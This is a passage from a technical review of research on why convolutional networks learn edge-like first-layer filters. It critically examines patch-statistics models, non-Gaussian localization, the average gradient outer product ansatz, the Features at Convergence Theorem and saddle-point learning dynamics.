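The coarse pattern grows faster at first because it varies more, which makes its gradient larger. The coarse pattern has nearly reached its final value by step 10, while the fine pattern keeps growing for hundreds of steps and overtakes it at about step 21. Similar equations govern the order in which linear networks learn. In the limit, e is proportional to 1/λ. The filters respond most strongly to the patterns that vary least, so every component contributes equally to the variance of the responses, which is called whitening.

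With many components, the formula gives a hump like the one in real networks. For small learning rates, the peak is near λ = 1.12/√(ηt), or about 0.16 at step 100 in this example, and it moves towards finer patterns as training continues. So the preference for intermediate frequencies may only reflect when training stopped.

The derivation has two weak points. First, neighbouring patches in a real image overlap, so they are strongly correlated. Averaging overlapping patches over a whole image gives a patch whose pixels all have almost the same colour, apart from effects at the image's border. The derivation would then imply that a linear network of this kind could learn little except the image's mean colour. Second, the proof relies on the sizes of the chance correlations converging to values proportional to λ_i as the data grow, but their average size shrinks at the same rate as their scatter.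 The size of a single b_i therefore varies by about 75% around its mean however large the training set is, so the formula gives a typical profile and not the exact result of one training run.

Given these problems, the best reason to take the formula seriously is that it fits real, nonlinear networks. Its correlation with their profiles is 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 on average for five networks trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.1 for random filters. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t to give the best fit, and two smooth humps correlate well even if they differ in detail.

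Their interventions are more convincing. When they multiplied one principal component by a constant in every patch, the profile of a VGG trained on the altered images changed as the formula predicts. They also checked directly for whitening. In the original images, colour values ten pixels apart have a correlation above 0.5. Random filters barely change this correlation, while learned filters reduce it to about 0.2. Perfect whitening would reduce it to zero.

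Real labels behave like random ones in these experiments because a small patch gives almost no information about the class of the image. Chowers and Weiss measured the correlation between labels and patch components in CIFAR-10 and in ten classes of ImageNet, and found it close to zero for every class. To break this condition, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much energy their patches had along the 15th component and divided them into ten equal classes. The correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels dropped to around zero.

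So labels can shape first-layer filters if they depend on the content of small patches. The new labels also depended on squared coefficients, which a linear network can't compute, so the nonlinear network must have used information that the formula leaves out. (The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, which records the input directions that most affect the output, is one attempt to describe this influence.)

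### Very different filters with the same profile

The energy profile gives the total sensitivity to each frequency but doesn't determine the shape of any single filter. If W is the matrix with the filters as its rows, then e_i² = u_iᵀWᵀWu_i/K, so the profile depends only on the product WᵀW. Rotating the set of filters, which replaces each filter with a mixture of all of them, leaves this product unchanged.

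Take again two neighbouring pixels with variance 1 and covariance 0.9. Both of these pairs of filters whiten them:

```
pair A:   ( 0.51,  0.51)   and   ( 2.24, -2.24)
pair B:   ( 1.94, -1.22)   and   (-1.22,  1.94)
```

Pair A consists of a brightness filter and an edge filter. In pair B, each filter centres on one pixel and subtracts part of the neighbouring pixel's value. The two pairs have identical energy profiles.

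Bell and Sejnowski show the same freedom in full-sized patches. Suitably rescaled principal components whiten the patches, and they look like waves that cover the whole patch. Requiring W to be symmetric gives another whitening solution, whose filters are one-pixel spots with a surround of the opposite sign. The ICA filters also whiten the patches, to a good approximation, and they look like edges. All three sets have the profile e ∝ 1/λ, so a formula for the profile can't explain why a network learns edges instead of spots or waves. This hardly matters for 3 by 3 filters, which have little room to be anything but local, but it means the formula doesn't explain the most visible property of AlexNet's 11 by 11 filters, that they look like edges.

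The shapes of the filters may not matter for some purposes. Maennel and colleagues found that training a small network on randomly labelled images made it learn a second task faster. When they replaced the learned filters with random samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the network kept nearly all of the speed-up, even though the samples' shapes were otherwise arbitrary.

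### What non-Gaussian statistics add

Photographs have a great deal of structure beyond their mean and covariance, while a Gaussian distribution has none. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested whether this extra structure makes filters local. They used artificial images in which they could add or remove the structure.

To make each image, Ingrosso and Goldt drew a smooth field of Gaussian noise, multiplied it by a gain factor g, and passed it through a function that flattens large values. A high gain produces nearly uniform bright and dark regions separated by sharp edges, while a low gain leaves the field almost Gaussian. The images were 28 by 28 pixels and belonged to two classes, which differed only in how far correlations between pixels extended (a length of 2.8 or 5.6 pixels). For the control, they generated Gaussian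 images, which look blurred, with exactly the same covariance as each class.

The network had one fully connected layer of 100 hidden units, so each unit had a separate weight for every pixel, and nothing in the architecture favoured local patterns. On the sharp-edged images, it reached more than 98% accuracy. About half the units developed weights that were large only in one small region, and the weights of the other half formed waves across the whole image. On the Gaussian control, accuracy was slightly lower and every unit's weights formed waves. The two kinds of image have the same covariance, so the local patterns must come from the non-Gaussian statistics.

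In a one-dimensional version of the task, the local patterns together covered the whole input and closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data. A convolutional network therefore isn't needed to produce local filters, at least on this task.

Ingrosso and Goldt traced the mechanism in a model with a single unit. The change in its weights w has one part that depends on the covariance and another of the form

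Σ_jkl ΔT_ijkl w_j w_k w_l

where ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the fourth-order statistics that the covariance doesn't determine. For Gaussian inputs, ΔT is zero. For the sharp-edged images, its main components are concentrated in small regions, and the product of three weights gives an advantage to weights that are already large. A cluster of slightly larger weights can therefore grow at the expense of the others. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted this term, the unit never developed a local pattern, whatever the gain.

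Non-Gaussian data are not enough, however. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, analysed a single ReLU unit on the same task and found that the outcome depends largely on the excess kurtosis of the pixel values. This number is 0 for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with heavier tails, and −2 for pixels that are always either 1 or −1, which is the lowest possible value. Early in training, the weights approximately follow

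dw/dt ∝ φ(Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the two classes. The second term limits the size of the weights. The function φ depends on the distribution of the pixel values. With sufficiently negative excess kurtosis, φ rises faster than a straight line, so neighbourhoods with large weights outgrow the others and the unit becomes local. With sufficiently positive excess kurtosis, φ flattens and the unit learns a wave. In 26 of 28 runs on data with pixels of 1 and −1, the equation also predicted exactly where the local pattern would form.

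Lufkin and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the unit learns waves from any elliptical distribution. Such distributions have elliptical contours of equal probability, as a Gaussian does, but their tails can be heavy enough to make the kurtosis infinite. ICA, by contrast, found local filters in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, for which the theory predicts that a classification network would learn waves. Edge filters in ICA are therefore weaker evidence about classification networks than their resemblance to the networks' filters suggests.

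The condition for local filters may not hold in photographs. Bell and Sejnowski's one-pixel spot filters turn each pixel into a whitened version of itself, and the excess kurtosis of their outputs averaged 4.5, which is too high to meet the condition. The excess kurtosis of unwhitened pixels could be very different, and Lufkin and colleagues tested only artificial data. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks trained to classify real images don't develop local patterns without special techniques.

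A bigger gap is that the units in Lufkin and colleagues' model don't become selective for orientation. The researchers suggest that noise may be a missing ingredient. Sparse coding and ICA do produce oriented filters from photographs, but they use objectives that a classification network doesn't have. So models trained by gradient descent on a classification task can explain local filters on artificial images, but none yet explains the oriented stripes in AlexNet.

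### Does convolution itself produce the filters?

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue that these filters come from convolution itself and not from the training images. An oriented bandpass filter, such as a Gabor filter, responds to stripes of a certain width and angle. They start from the fact that waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution, meaning that a convolution can change the strength and phase of a wave but not its frequency or direction. Waves extend over the whole image, while a network's filters are small. Multiplying a wave by a window that fades out from the centre gives a Gabor-like filter. Hadji and Wildes conclude that such filters are the natural ones for a convolutional network to learn, in every layer and whatever the training data.

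The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with any filter, including a random one, so this property can't explain why a network learns one filter rather than another. Hadji and Wildes add that bandpass filters can represent any local signal, but so can single-pixel filters, or any other set that spans the space of patches. The argument doesn't involve the loss or the gradient, so it doesn't explain why training would move towards one of these sets rather than another.

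The claim that the training data don't matter also conflicts with Chowers and Weiss's intervention, which kept the architecture fixed and altered the filters' energy profile by changing the patch statistics. Ingrosso and Goldt's Gaussian control is less direct evidence against the claim because its network was fully connected.

Hadji and Wildes fitted Gabor-like functions to the filters in every convolutional layer of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Most of the root-mean-square errors were below 0.01. In AlexNet, the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in every later one. However, the errors appear to be in the units of the weights themselves, so a filter with small weights gets a small error even if the function fits badly. AlexNet's weights had a standard deviation of 0.01 before training, so even a random filter could have had an error of about 0.01. Hadji and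 Wildes don't report fits to untrained filters, with errors scaled by the size of the weights, which would settle whether the low errors reflect a good fit.

They also cite simulations from 1986 in which Ralph Linsker obtained oriented units from random noise. Those simulations used a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, instead of gradient descent on a loss. Neighbouring units also shared many inputs, so the noise was already correlated by the time it reached the later layers, where the oriented units formed. The architecture mattered in these simulations because it created statistics for the units to learn from.

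Something similar may be true of convolutional networks. If the statistics of images are the same at every position, the principal components of large patches are approximately waves, whatever the images show. A small filter can contain only part of a long wave. This explains why it is convenient to describe the filters by frequency. Which frequencies they respond to, and whether they look like edges, spots or whole waves, still depends on the data and the training.

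## How the training signal fixes a layer's filters

The statistics of image patches do much to explain which frequencies the first-layer filters respond to. The training signal enters through the coefficients δ_p in the filter gradient, Σ_p δ_p x_p. In several recent papers, researchers look for a formula that connects this signal to the trained filters.

### The average gradient outer product

Take a trained network with output f and a single patch p of an input image. The gradient ∇_p f lists how fast the output would change if each pixel of that patch became brighter. (The calculation treats overlapping patches as separate inputs.) Multiplying this vector by its own transpose gives a matrix, and averaging the matrices over all patches in the training images gives the average gradient outer product:

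AGOP = average over p of (∇_p f)(∇_p f)ᵀ

If the network has several outputs, the AGOP is the sum of their matrices. The leading eigenvector of the AGOP is the change to a patch that has the largest mean squared effect on the output.

Suppose each patch is a pair of neighbouring pixels (a, b), and the output is the total contrast in the image, the sum of |b − a| over all patches. Where b is brighter, the gradient is (−1, 1). Where a is brighter, it is (1, −1). Both have the same outer product, so the average is

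```
AGOP =   1  -1
        -1   1
```

The AGOP has eigenvalue 2 for the edge direction (1, −1)/√2 and 0 for the brightness direction (1, 1)/√2. In the earlier example of two pixels with covariance 0.9, the variance of the patches was 19 times as large along the brightness direction as along the edge direction. The AGOP reverses that ranking because it measures how much the output depends on each direction rather than how much the data varies along it.

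A network can compute this output with two ReLU filters, (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If these filters are the rows of W, then WᵀW is twice the AGOP.

### The ansatz and its evidence

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, proposed that something similar holds in every convolutional layer. Their convolutional neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) is that after training

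WᵀW ∝ AGOP

where the AGOP uses patches of that layer's own input. The matrix WᵀW, which also determines the energy profile, is the covariance of the filters, without subtracting their mean.

They tested the ansatz on networks pretrained on ImageNet by correlating the entries of WᵀW with those of the AGOP. The correlation was above 0.9 for every layer of AlexNet and VGG-13, and for most layers of the other VGG and ResNet models. As a control, they checked that WᵀW had moved far from its initial value. In ResNets, the two matrices correlated less at random initialisation than after training. In small networks trained on ten datasets, larger patches lowered the agreement slightly and max pooling raised it.

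These are impressive results for networks trained with so many practical tricks, but a correlation of 0.9 is less demanding than it sounds. A patch affects the output only through the filter responses Wx_p, so the chain rule gives

AGOP = WᵀSW

where S is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to those responses. The same W appears on both sides of the ansatz, and if S were the identity matrix, the two sides would match whatever the network had learned.

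Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured how much of the agreement comes from this shared factor. They trained a fully connected network on an artificial function of five relevant inputs, and the two matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.93. Replacing S's eigenvectors with random ones, while keeping its eigenvalues, lowered the similarity to 0.53. So a good part of the match did not depend on S's eigenvectors, but training had also aligned S with the weights.

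A high correlation doesn't establish proportionality either. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give a small counterexample, in which the target is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and the four combinations of signs are equally likely. A network with the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) fits it perfectly. The gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), depending on the signs, so

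```
WᵀW =   1   0        AGOP =   0.50  0.25
        0   1                 0.25  0.50
```

The filters respond equally in all directions, while the AGOP has eigenvalue 0.75 along (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1). Raising the AGOP to a power doesn't make the two matrices proportional, because its eigenvalues stay different. Yet the ordinary correlation between their entries is exactly 1, since a straight line maps the filter matrix's entries of 1 and 0 to the AGOP's entries of 0.50 and 0.25. Matrices from real layers are much larger, so a perfect correlation is less likely to occur by accident, but it still can't distinguish proportional matrices from ones that resemble each other more loosely.

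### One step from zero

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues also prove the ansatz for a single step of gradient descent on the squared error. They assume that the filters and the output start at zero, and that the later layers initially treat every position in the image alike.

Under these conditions, the step makes every filter a multiple of the same vector s, the sum of all training patches, each weighted by its image's label. The output can then depend on a patch only through s·x_p, so its gradient with respect to any patch points along s. Both WᵀW and the AGOP are multiples of ssᵀ, so the ansatz holds.

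The proof is correct, but it would work for any layer whose filters are all multiples of one vector, and it doesn't cover a layer with filters of many orientations. It also doesn't produce an edge filter. The sum covers all positions equally, so the filter after this step has nearly uniform colour, which is the same averaging problem as in Chowers and Weiss's derivation. If edge filters come from the AGOP, they must form in later steps.

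*Feature learning as alignment* follows the start of training from random weights instead. For a fully connected layer, let x_i be the layer's input for example i, r_i the rate at which the loss changes with the network's output, and g_i the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's responses. After a short time, the change in the weights, ΔW, is proportional to −Σ_i r_i g_i x_iᵀ. Substituting this gives

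ΔWᵀΔW ∝ Σ_ij r_i r_j · (g_i·g_j) · x_i x_jᵀ

ΔWᵀSΔW ∝ Σ_ij r_i r_j · [average over l of (g_i·g_l)(g_l·g_j)] · x_i x_jᵀ

Both sums run over pairs of examples, with the same inputs and label-dependent factors, and differ only in how they weight each pair. The sum for the weights compares examples i and j directly, while the sum for the AGOP compares them through their similarities to every other example l. Two examples that resemble each other usually resemble the same others, so the sums tend to agree.

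Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala prove that the agreement becomes perfect at the start of training in one high-dimensional case, where the inputs are uniform on a sphere, the network has one infinitely wide hidden layer, and the target has a linear part. They also construct a dataset for which the agreement is poor, and their theory accurately predicts the level of agreement. So how well the ansatz holds depends partly on the data, even at the start of training.

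This analysis describes the change in the weights, whereas WᵀW also includes the initial weights. With a large initialisation, ordinary training on the artificial task left WᵀW close to the identity, as we would expect near the lazy regime. The researchers then fixed the size of each layer's steps, making them large in the first layer and tiny elsewhere. The similarity rose to nearly 1 at every initialisation scale, and the first-layer weights picked out the relevant inputs much better. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlations in finished networks, because changing how far a layer moved produced the predicted change in its features.

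### Edge detectors without a neural network

If the AGOP captures what a layer learns, a model with no trainable filters should be able to learn the same features from it. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues built such a model, the convolutional recursive feature machine (ConvRFM). It uses a kernel that compares two images patch by patch, at matching positions, and averages the results. The comparison of patches x and z depends on the dot product xᵀz, which ConvRFM replaces with xᵀMz. The matrix M starts as the identity, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

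1. Fit the labels by kernel regression, which gives a predictor f(x) = Σ_i α_i K_M(x_i, x). The fit has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient descent.
2. Compute the gradient of f with respect to every patch of every training image, and average the outer products to get the AGOP.
3. Set M equal to the AGOP. This has the same effect as multiplying every patch by the square root of M before using the original kernel.

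In the two-pixel example, with patches x = (a, b) and z = (a′, b′), step 3 would give xᵀMz = (b − a)(b′ − a′). The kernel would then depend on the patches' contrast but not their brightness.

The researchers ran ConvRFM on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, using 3 by 3 pixel patches for one kernel and 7 by 7 for another. The leading eigenvectors of M resembled edge detectors. Applying these matrices to ImageNet photographs highlighted the edges of objects, even though those images were much larger and showed different things. Training on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs also produced edge detectors, and the eigenvectors often looked like Gabor filters of various orientations.

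So edge detectors don't require a neural network or gradient descent on filters. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the AGOP the mathematical origin of edge detectors in convolutional networks, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The kernel works on patches, and the gradients of its predictor are built largely from training patches. Matrices built from patches of photographs tend to have wave-like eigenvectors, and in a 3 by 3 patch a low-frequency wave looks much like an edge filter. Running ConvRFM on randomly labelled images would show how much the labels contribute, but the paper reports no such run.

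The accuracy results also limit how much the edge features can explain. Deep ConvRFM extends the method to several layers. After finding M, it draws random filters from a Gaussian with covariance M, applies them and a nonlinearity to the images, and runs ConvRFM again on the result.

| Dataset | Fixed kernel | ConvRFM | Deep ConvRFM | Network with three convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
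| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.4% | 85.0% | 87.3% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 29.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 91.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 86.0% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 88.4% |

Learning features helped with house numbers and helped a lot in artificial tasks where a digit or bar was hidden in a noisy background. On CIFAR-10, edge detectors appeared but added only 0.2 percentage points. This agrees with Chowers and Weiss's finding that deep networks can classify the same images about as well with a frozen random first layer.

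A fixed kernel learns no features, but its gradients can reveal good ones. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove that this can happen with too few examples for the kernel to predict accurately. Their target is a polynomial that depends on only a few directions in a d-dimensional input. If the polynomial has degree 4, accurate kernel prediction needs roughly d⁴ examples. But if its terms up to degree 2 involve all the relevant directions, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) recovers those directions with slightly more than d² examples. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is a little over ten thousand examples instead of a hundred million.

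The next round of fitting can then concentrate on the directions found with the AGOP, which is a good reason to repeat the procedure. The proof assumes that input coordinates are independently 1 or −1, so it doesn't apply directly to image patches, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) show that in a linear version of the algorithm, the learned matrix stays close to the one that infinite data would give at every round, including the later ones. With n examples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This result describes the path of the recursive algorithm, which may differ from the path of gradient descent in a network.

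### What must be true when training stops

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the gradient of the training objective is zero once training has converged. With weight decay, which most training includes, that objective is the loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights.

For a convolutional layer, the result follows from the filter gradient introduced earlier. Let δ_kp be the rate at which the loss on a training image changes with the response of filter w_k to patch p. With n training images, a zero gradient means

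λw_k + (1/n) Σ_p δ_kp x_p = 0, so w_k = −(1/nλ) Σ_p δ_kp x_p

Each finished filter is therefore a weighted sum of training patches, with nothing left over from its random starting weights. To get WᵀW, multiply each w_k by its own transpose and add up the results. Substituting the formula for one of the two copies of w_k gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ_p (Σ_k δ_kp w_k) x_pᵀ

By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is the gradient of the loss with respect to patch p. Writing it as d_p gives the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT) for patches:

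WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ_p d_p x_pᵀ

The AGOP multiplies a gradient of the output by itself, while FACT multiplies a gradient of the loss by the patch. FACT also gives the scale of WᵀW and holds exactly for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested FACT on fully connected networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. At the end of training, FACT generally matched WᵀW better than the AGOP did. On CIFAR-10, however, its correlation with WᵀW was low for most of training and then rose sharply to nearly 1. FACT is therefore a poor guide to how features develop, as the researchers acknowledge.

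They also explain why the ansatz usually agrees with FACT, at least for kernels that depend only on xᵀMz. For these kernels, the AGOP and the FACT matrix (multiplied by M) are both weighted sums over the same pairs of training examples. FACT weights each pair by how similar the two examples are directly, while the AGOP weights it by how similar they are by way of all the other examples. The analysis of early training found the same difference between the weights and their AGOP. On a modular arithmetic task, the two measures were almost proportional, with an R² of 0.987. A recursive feature machine that used FACT instead of the AGOP also did about as well on 120 tabular datasets (85.2% against 85.1%, and 83.7% with no feature learning). The success of these machines therefore gives little reason to prefer one formula to the other.

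### When the AGOP is wrong

Boix-Adsera and colleagues then built a case where the formulas give different results. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly every input is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability 0.00001, an input instead has coordinates drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has one hidden layer and squares its filter responses.

At the common point, the gradient of the target is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). Changing x₃ or x₄ alone has no effect there because the other is zero. The AGOP therefore consists almost entirely of x₁ and x₂. But to fit the rare inputs, the network must also represent x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times larger. The diagonal entries below are for a network that computes the target exactly with the smallest possible weights.

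| | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| WᵀW | 0.06 | 0.79 |

In a trained network, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for FACT. The FACT figure is mostly evidence that training had nearly converged, since FACT must hold at convergence. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also prove that, for any chosen power of the AGOP, some version of this example makes the similarity as small as desired.

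Real datasets don't repeat one input 99,999 times out of 100,000, so the example doesn't cast much doubt on the measurements in AlexNet. But it shows that the ansatz doesn't properly account for features that matter only on rare inputs. The layer's weights must support these features too, but the AGOP emphasizes features according to how much they affect the output on typical inputs.

Depth causes a different problem. Tansley and colleagues studied networks with L layers and no nonlinearities, and proved that the correct relation for the first layer is

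W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L)

The proof assumes continuous-time gradient descent from balanced weights, meaning W_l W_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} for every pair of neighbouring layers. Each layer then contributes an equal share of the total stretching. If the AGOP has eigenvalues 16 and 1 and the network has four layers, the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ are 2 and 1, a ratio of 2:1 rather than the 16:1 that simple proportionality would predict. If the weights start unbalanced, weight decay removes the imbalance over time, and the relation holds in the limit.

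If the weights start balanced, this relation holds throughout training and even before the first step, so it doesn't by itself show that the network has learned anything. In one experiment with five linear layers and ordinary random weights, the cosine similarity was already 0.915 before training, and it rose to 1.000. A correct AGOP also doesn't guarantee a correct output, because adding a large constant to every prediction leaves all the gradients unchanged.

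FACT has a similar limitation as an explanation. It holds wherever the gradient with respect to the layer's weights is zero, whether the network has found a good solution or a bad one. For example, a network with squared responses and all its weights at zero satisfies it. Training could reach many sets of filters that meet the condition, and explaining which set it reaches requires an account of the path that gradient descent takes.

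### Why random labels can give the same profile

VGG-11 had nearly the same energy profile when trained on random labels as when trained on true ones. This is surprising if a layer's filters match the AGOP, because the AGOP depends on what the network has learned to predict, so different labels should give different filters.

Chowers and Weiss's linear model shows how both findings can be true. The gradient with respect to every patch points along the average filter ā, so the AGOP is proportional to āāᵀ. If the filters start near zero, they all end up close to ā, and WᵀW is also proportional to āāᵀ. The ansatz therefore holds for any labels, and the typical profile is the same for true and random ones. In this model, the match between WᵀW and the AGOP is not evidence that the labels shaped the filters.

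The profile also covers only part of WᵀW, the diagonal entries when we write the matrix in terms of the principal components. For 3 by 3 colour patches, there are 27 diagonal entries and another 351 distinct entries off the diagonal. Suppose one component is a left-to-right change in brightness and another is a top-to-bottom change. The profile gives the layer's sensitivity to each, while the off-diagonal entry for the pair shows whether the filters favour edges that slope one way or the other. Labels that depended on the slope could change this entry without changing the profile.

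Maennel and colleagues' symmetry argument implies that these entries average to zero over training runs when the labels are random and the inputs are Gaussian. Comparing the entries between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels would therefore be a more sensitive test of whether labels shape the first layer. Neither the energy profile nor the correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP of the same network provides that comparison.

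Labels matter for a representation as a whole. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) compares hidden representations learned from correct labels and from random labels with those of a layer whose weights stay random. Classifiers using the random-label representation were consistently less accurate on new data than classifiers using the untrained random features. Training on random labels can therefore leave a network with a less useful representation than no training at all, even though it can give the first layer of a convolutional network a normal-looking frequency response.

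## The order in which features are learned: plateaus and saddle points

To explain why training reaches one set of filters and not another, we have to follow the weights from the start of training. The equations for how the weights change are too hard to solve for most networks, but they have an exact solution for a network without nonlinearities. That solution already has long plateaus, sudden drops in the loss and a predictable order of learning.

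### A linear network learns its strongest pattern first

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training equations of deep linear networks. The simplest case has two layers and whitened inputs. The correlations between inputs and labels form a matrix, which the singular value decomposition splits into modes. Each mode links one input pattern to one output pattern, and its singular value σ measures the strength of the link. In a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the strongest mode might separate animals from vehicles, and a weaker one might separate cats from dogs.

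If the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes don't affect one another. Each behaves like a tiny network with one weight a from the input pattern to a hidden unit and one weight b from there to the output pattern. The product s = ab is the strength that the network currently gives the mode, and the loss is ½(σ − s)². Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

da/dt = b(σ − s) and db/dt = a(σ − s)

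By the product rule, ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s). The difference a² − b² never changes, because both squares grow at the rate 2ab(σ − s). So weights that start balanced, with a = b, stay balanced. In that case a² + b² equals 2s, and

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

At s = 0 nothing moves, however large the error is, but any small positive s grows. The origin is therefore a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Near it, s grows exponentially at the rate 2σ. If s starts at s₀, it reaches half its target at time

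t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1) / (2σ)

For s₀ = 0.001, two modes of different strength develop as follows:

| Target | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| σ = 1 | 2.36 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

A network that has to learn both modes starts with a loss of about 8.5. The loss drops to about 0.5 as the network learns the first mode, then barely changes until about time 2. During this plateau, training might appear to have finished. The loss then falls to zero as the network learns the second mode.

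This order comes from having two layers. In a single-layer linear network, ds/dt = σ − s, so every mode that starts at zero gets halfway to its target at time 0.69, whatever its strength.

### Larger initial weights and the lazy regime

Starting at s₀ = 0.5 removes the plateaus. The strong mode reaches half its final value at time 0.24, and the weak mode starts at half its final value. This is not yet lazy training, because the strong mode's two weights each grow from 0.71 to 2.

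Lazy training needs large weights whose contributions cancel in the output. Suppose 100 hidden units serve one mode. Each has an incoming weight of 1. Half have an outgoing weight of 1 and the other half −1, so s starts at 0. The growth rate now contains a² + b² summed over all the units, which is 200, so ds/dt is approximately 200(σ − s). If every mode starts this way, they all approach their targets at the same rate and the loss falls smoothly. To reach s = 4, each weight only has to change by 0.02.

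A wide network can still learn some things before others when its inputs are not whitened. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, showed that the weights of sufficiently wide linear networks converge exponentially faster along the larger principal components of the data. They saw the same tendency in nonlinear networks, mostly early in training. Coarse patterns also grow first in Chowers and Weiss's formula. So learning some things before others is not, by itself, evidence of saddle points or of feature learning.

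### A convolutional filter keeps only a few frequencies

In *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) worked out the same dynamics for a linear convolutional network. The network has one filter, which is as large as the image and wraps around at its borders, and one fully connected layer. The modes come from the average image of each class.

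When each class consists of a single wave, the strength of every mode follows the same S-shaped curve as before, at a rate multiplied by n·d, where n is the width of the image in pixels and d is 1 for a uniform image and 1/√2 for any other wave. Convolution therefore speeds up learning overall, but slightly less for modes that aren't uniform.

The filter itself develops very differently from the weights of a fully connected layer, which take on the whole pattern of each mode. Let k_j be the strength of frequency j in the filter and φ_j the amount of that frequency in the mode. When no two modes share a frequency, approximately,

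d(k_j²)/dt ∝ k_j² φ_j (σ − s)

The growth rates of all the frequencies in a mode share the factor σ − s, so they all stop growing once the mode is fitted, regardless of which frequencies contributed most. Suppose two frequencies have φ = 0.8 and φ = 0.6, and both values of k_j² start at 0.001. When the first reaches 1, the second is only at 0.18. If both start at 0.000001, the second reaches only 0.03. Pinson and colleagues call this the dominant frequency bias. A frequency that dominates an early mode also starts with an advantage in later ones.

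On the first four classes of CIFAR-10, a fully connected linear network learned all the modes after about 18,000 samples and then began to overfit. The convolutional network needed many more samples but did not overfit. A deeper network with four convolutional layers, ReLU and pooling, trained on all ten classes, learned the modes in ordered stages, somewhat later than a linear network of the same depth. The modes reached the same final strengths in both networks, but the ReLU network reached a lower loss, so it must have learned something that the average class images don't contain.

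That extra part probably matters for edge detectors. A sum of a few image-wide waves isn't an edge filter, and an average image contains none of the higher-order statistics that made filters local in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments.

### Why there is a saddle at every stage

In a nonlinear network, the modes no longer separate, but similar plateaus appear. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain these plateaus by looking at what a wide network has in common with a narrower one.

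When a network with one filter fits the data as well as one filter can, adding a second ReLU filter whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero doesn't change the output. The new weights get no gradient, because the gradient of the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, and vice versa. The best one-filter solution is therefore also a point of zero gradient in the two-filter network. It is usually a saddle point, since a second filter could reduce the loss. By the same argument, the best two-filter solution is usually a saddle point in a three-filter network, and so on.

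Training can also move between these points without using all of the network's filters. Two filters with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. With ReLU, filters whose weights are positive multiples of each other also stay that way. A layer of 64 filters in two such groups can compute only what two filters could. Zhang and colleagues call such a set of weights an invariant manifold, because training that starts in it never leaves.

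Random weights don't start exactly on an invariant manifold, so training has to bring them close to it. The researchers found two mechanisms that do this in two-layer networks with small initial weights. When a unit's response is linear in its weights, all units turn towards the strongest mode. In the example with σ = 4 and σ = 1, if all weights start at 0.001, the weak mode's weights are still at about 0.006 when the strong mode's weights reach 1, so every unit has nearly the same direction.

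When the response is quadratic in the weights, single units grow much faster than the rest. A simple version is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, while the second has reached only 0.002.

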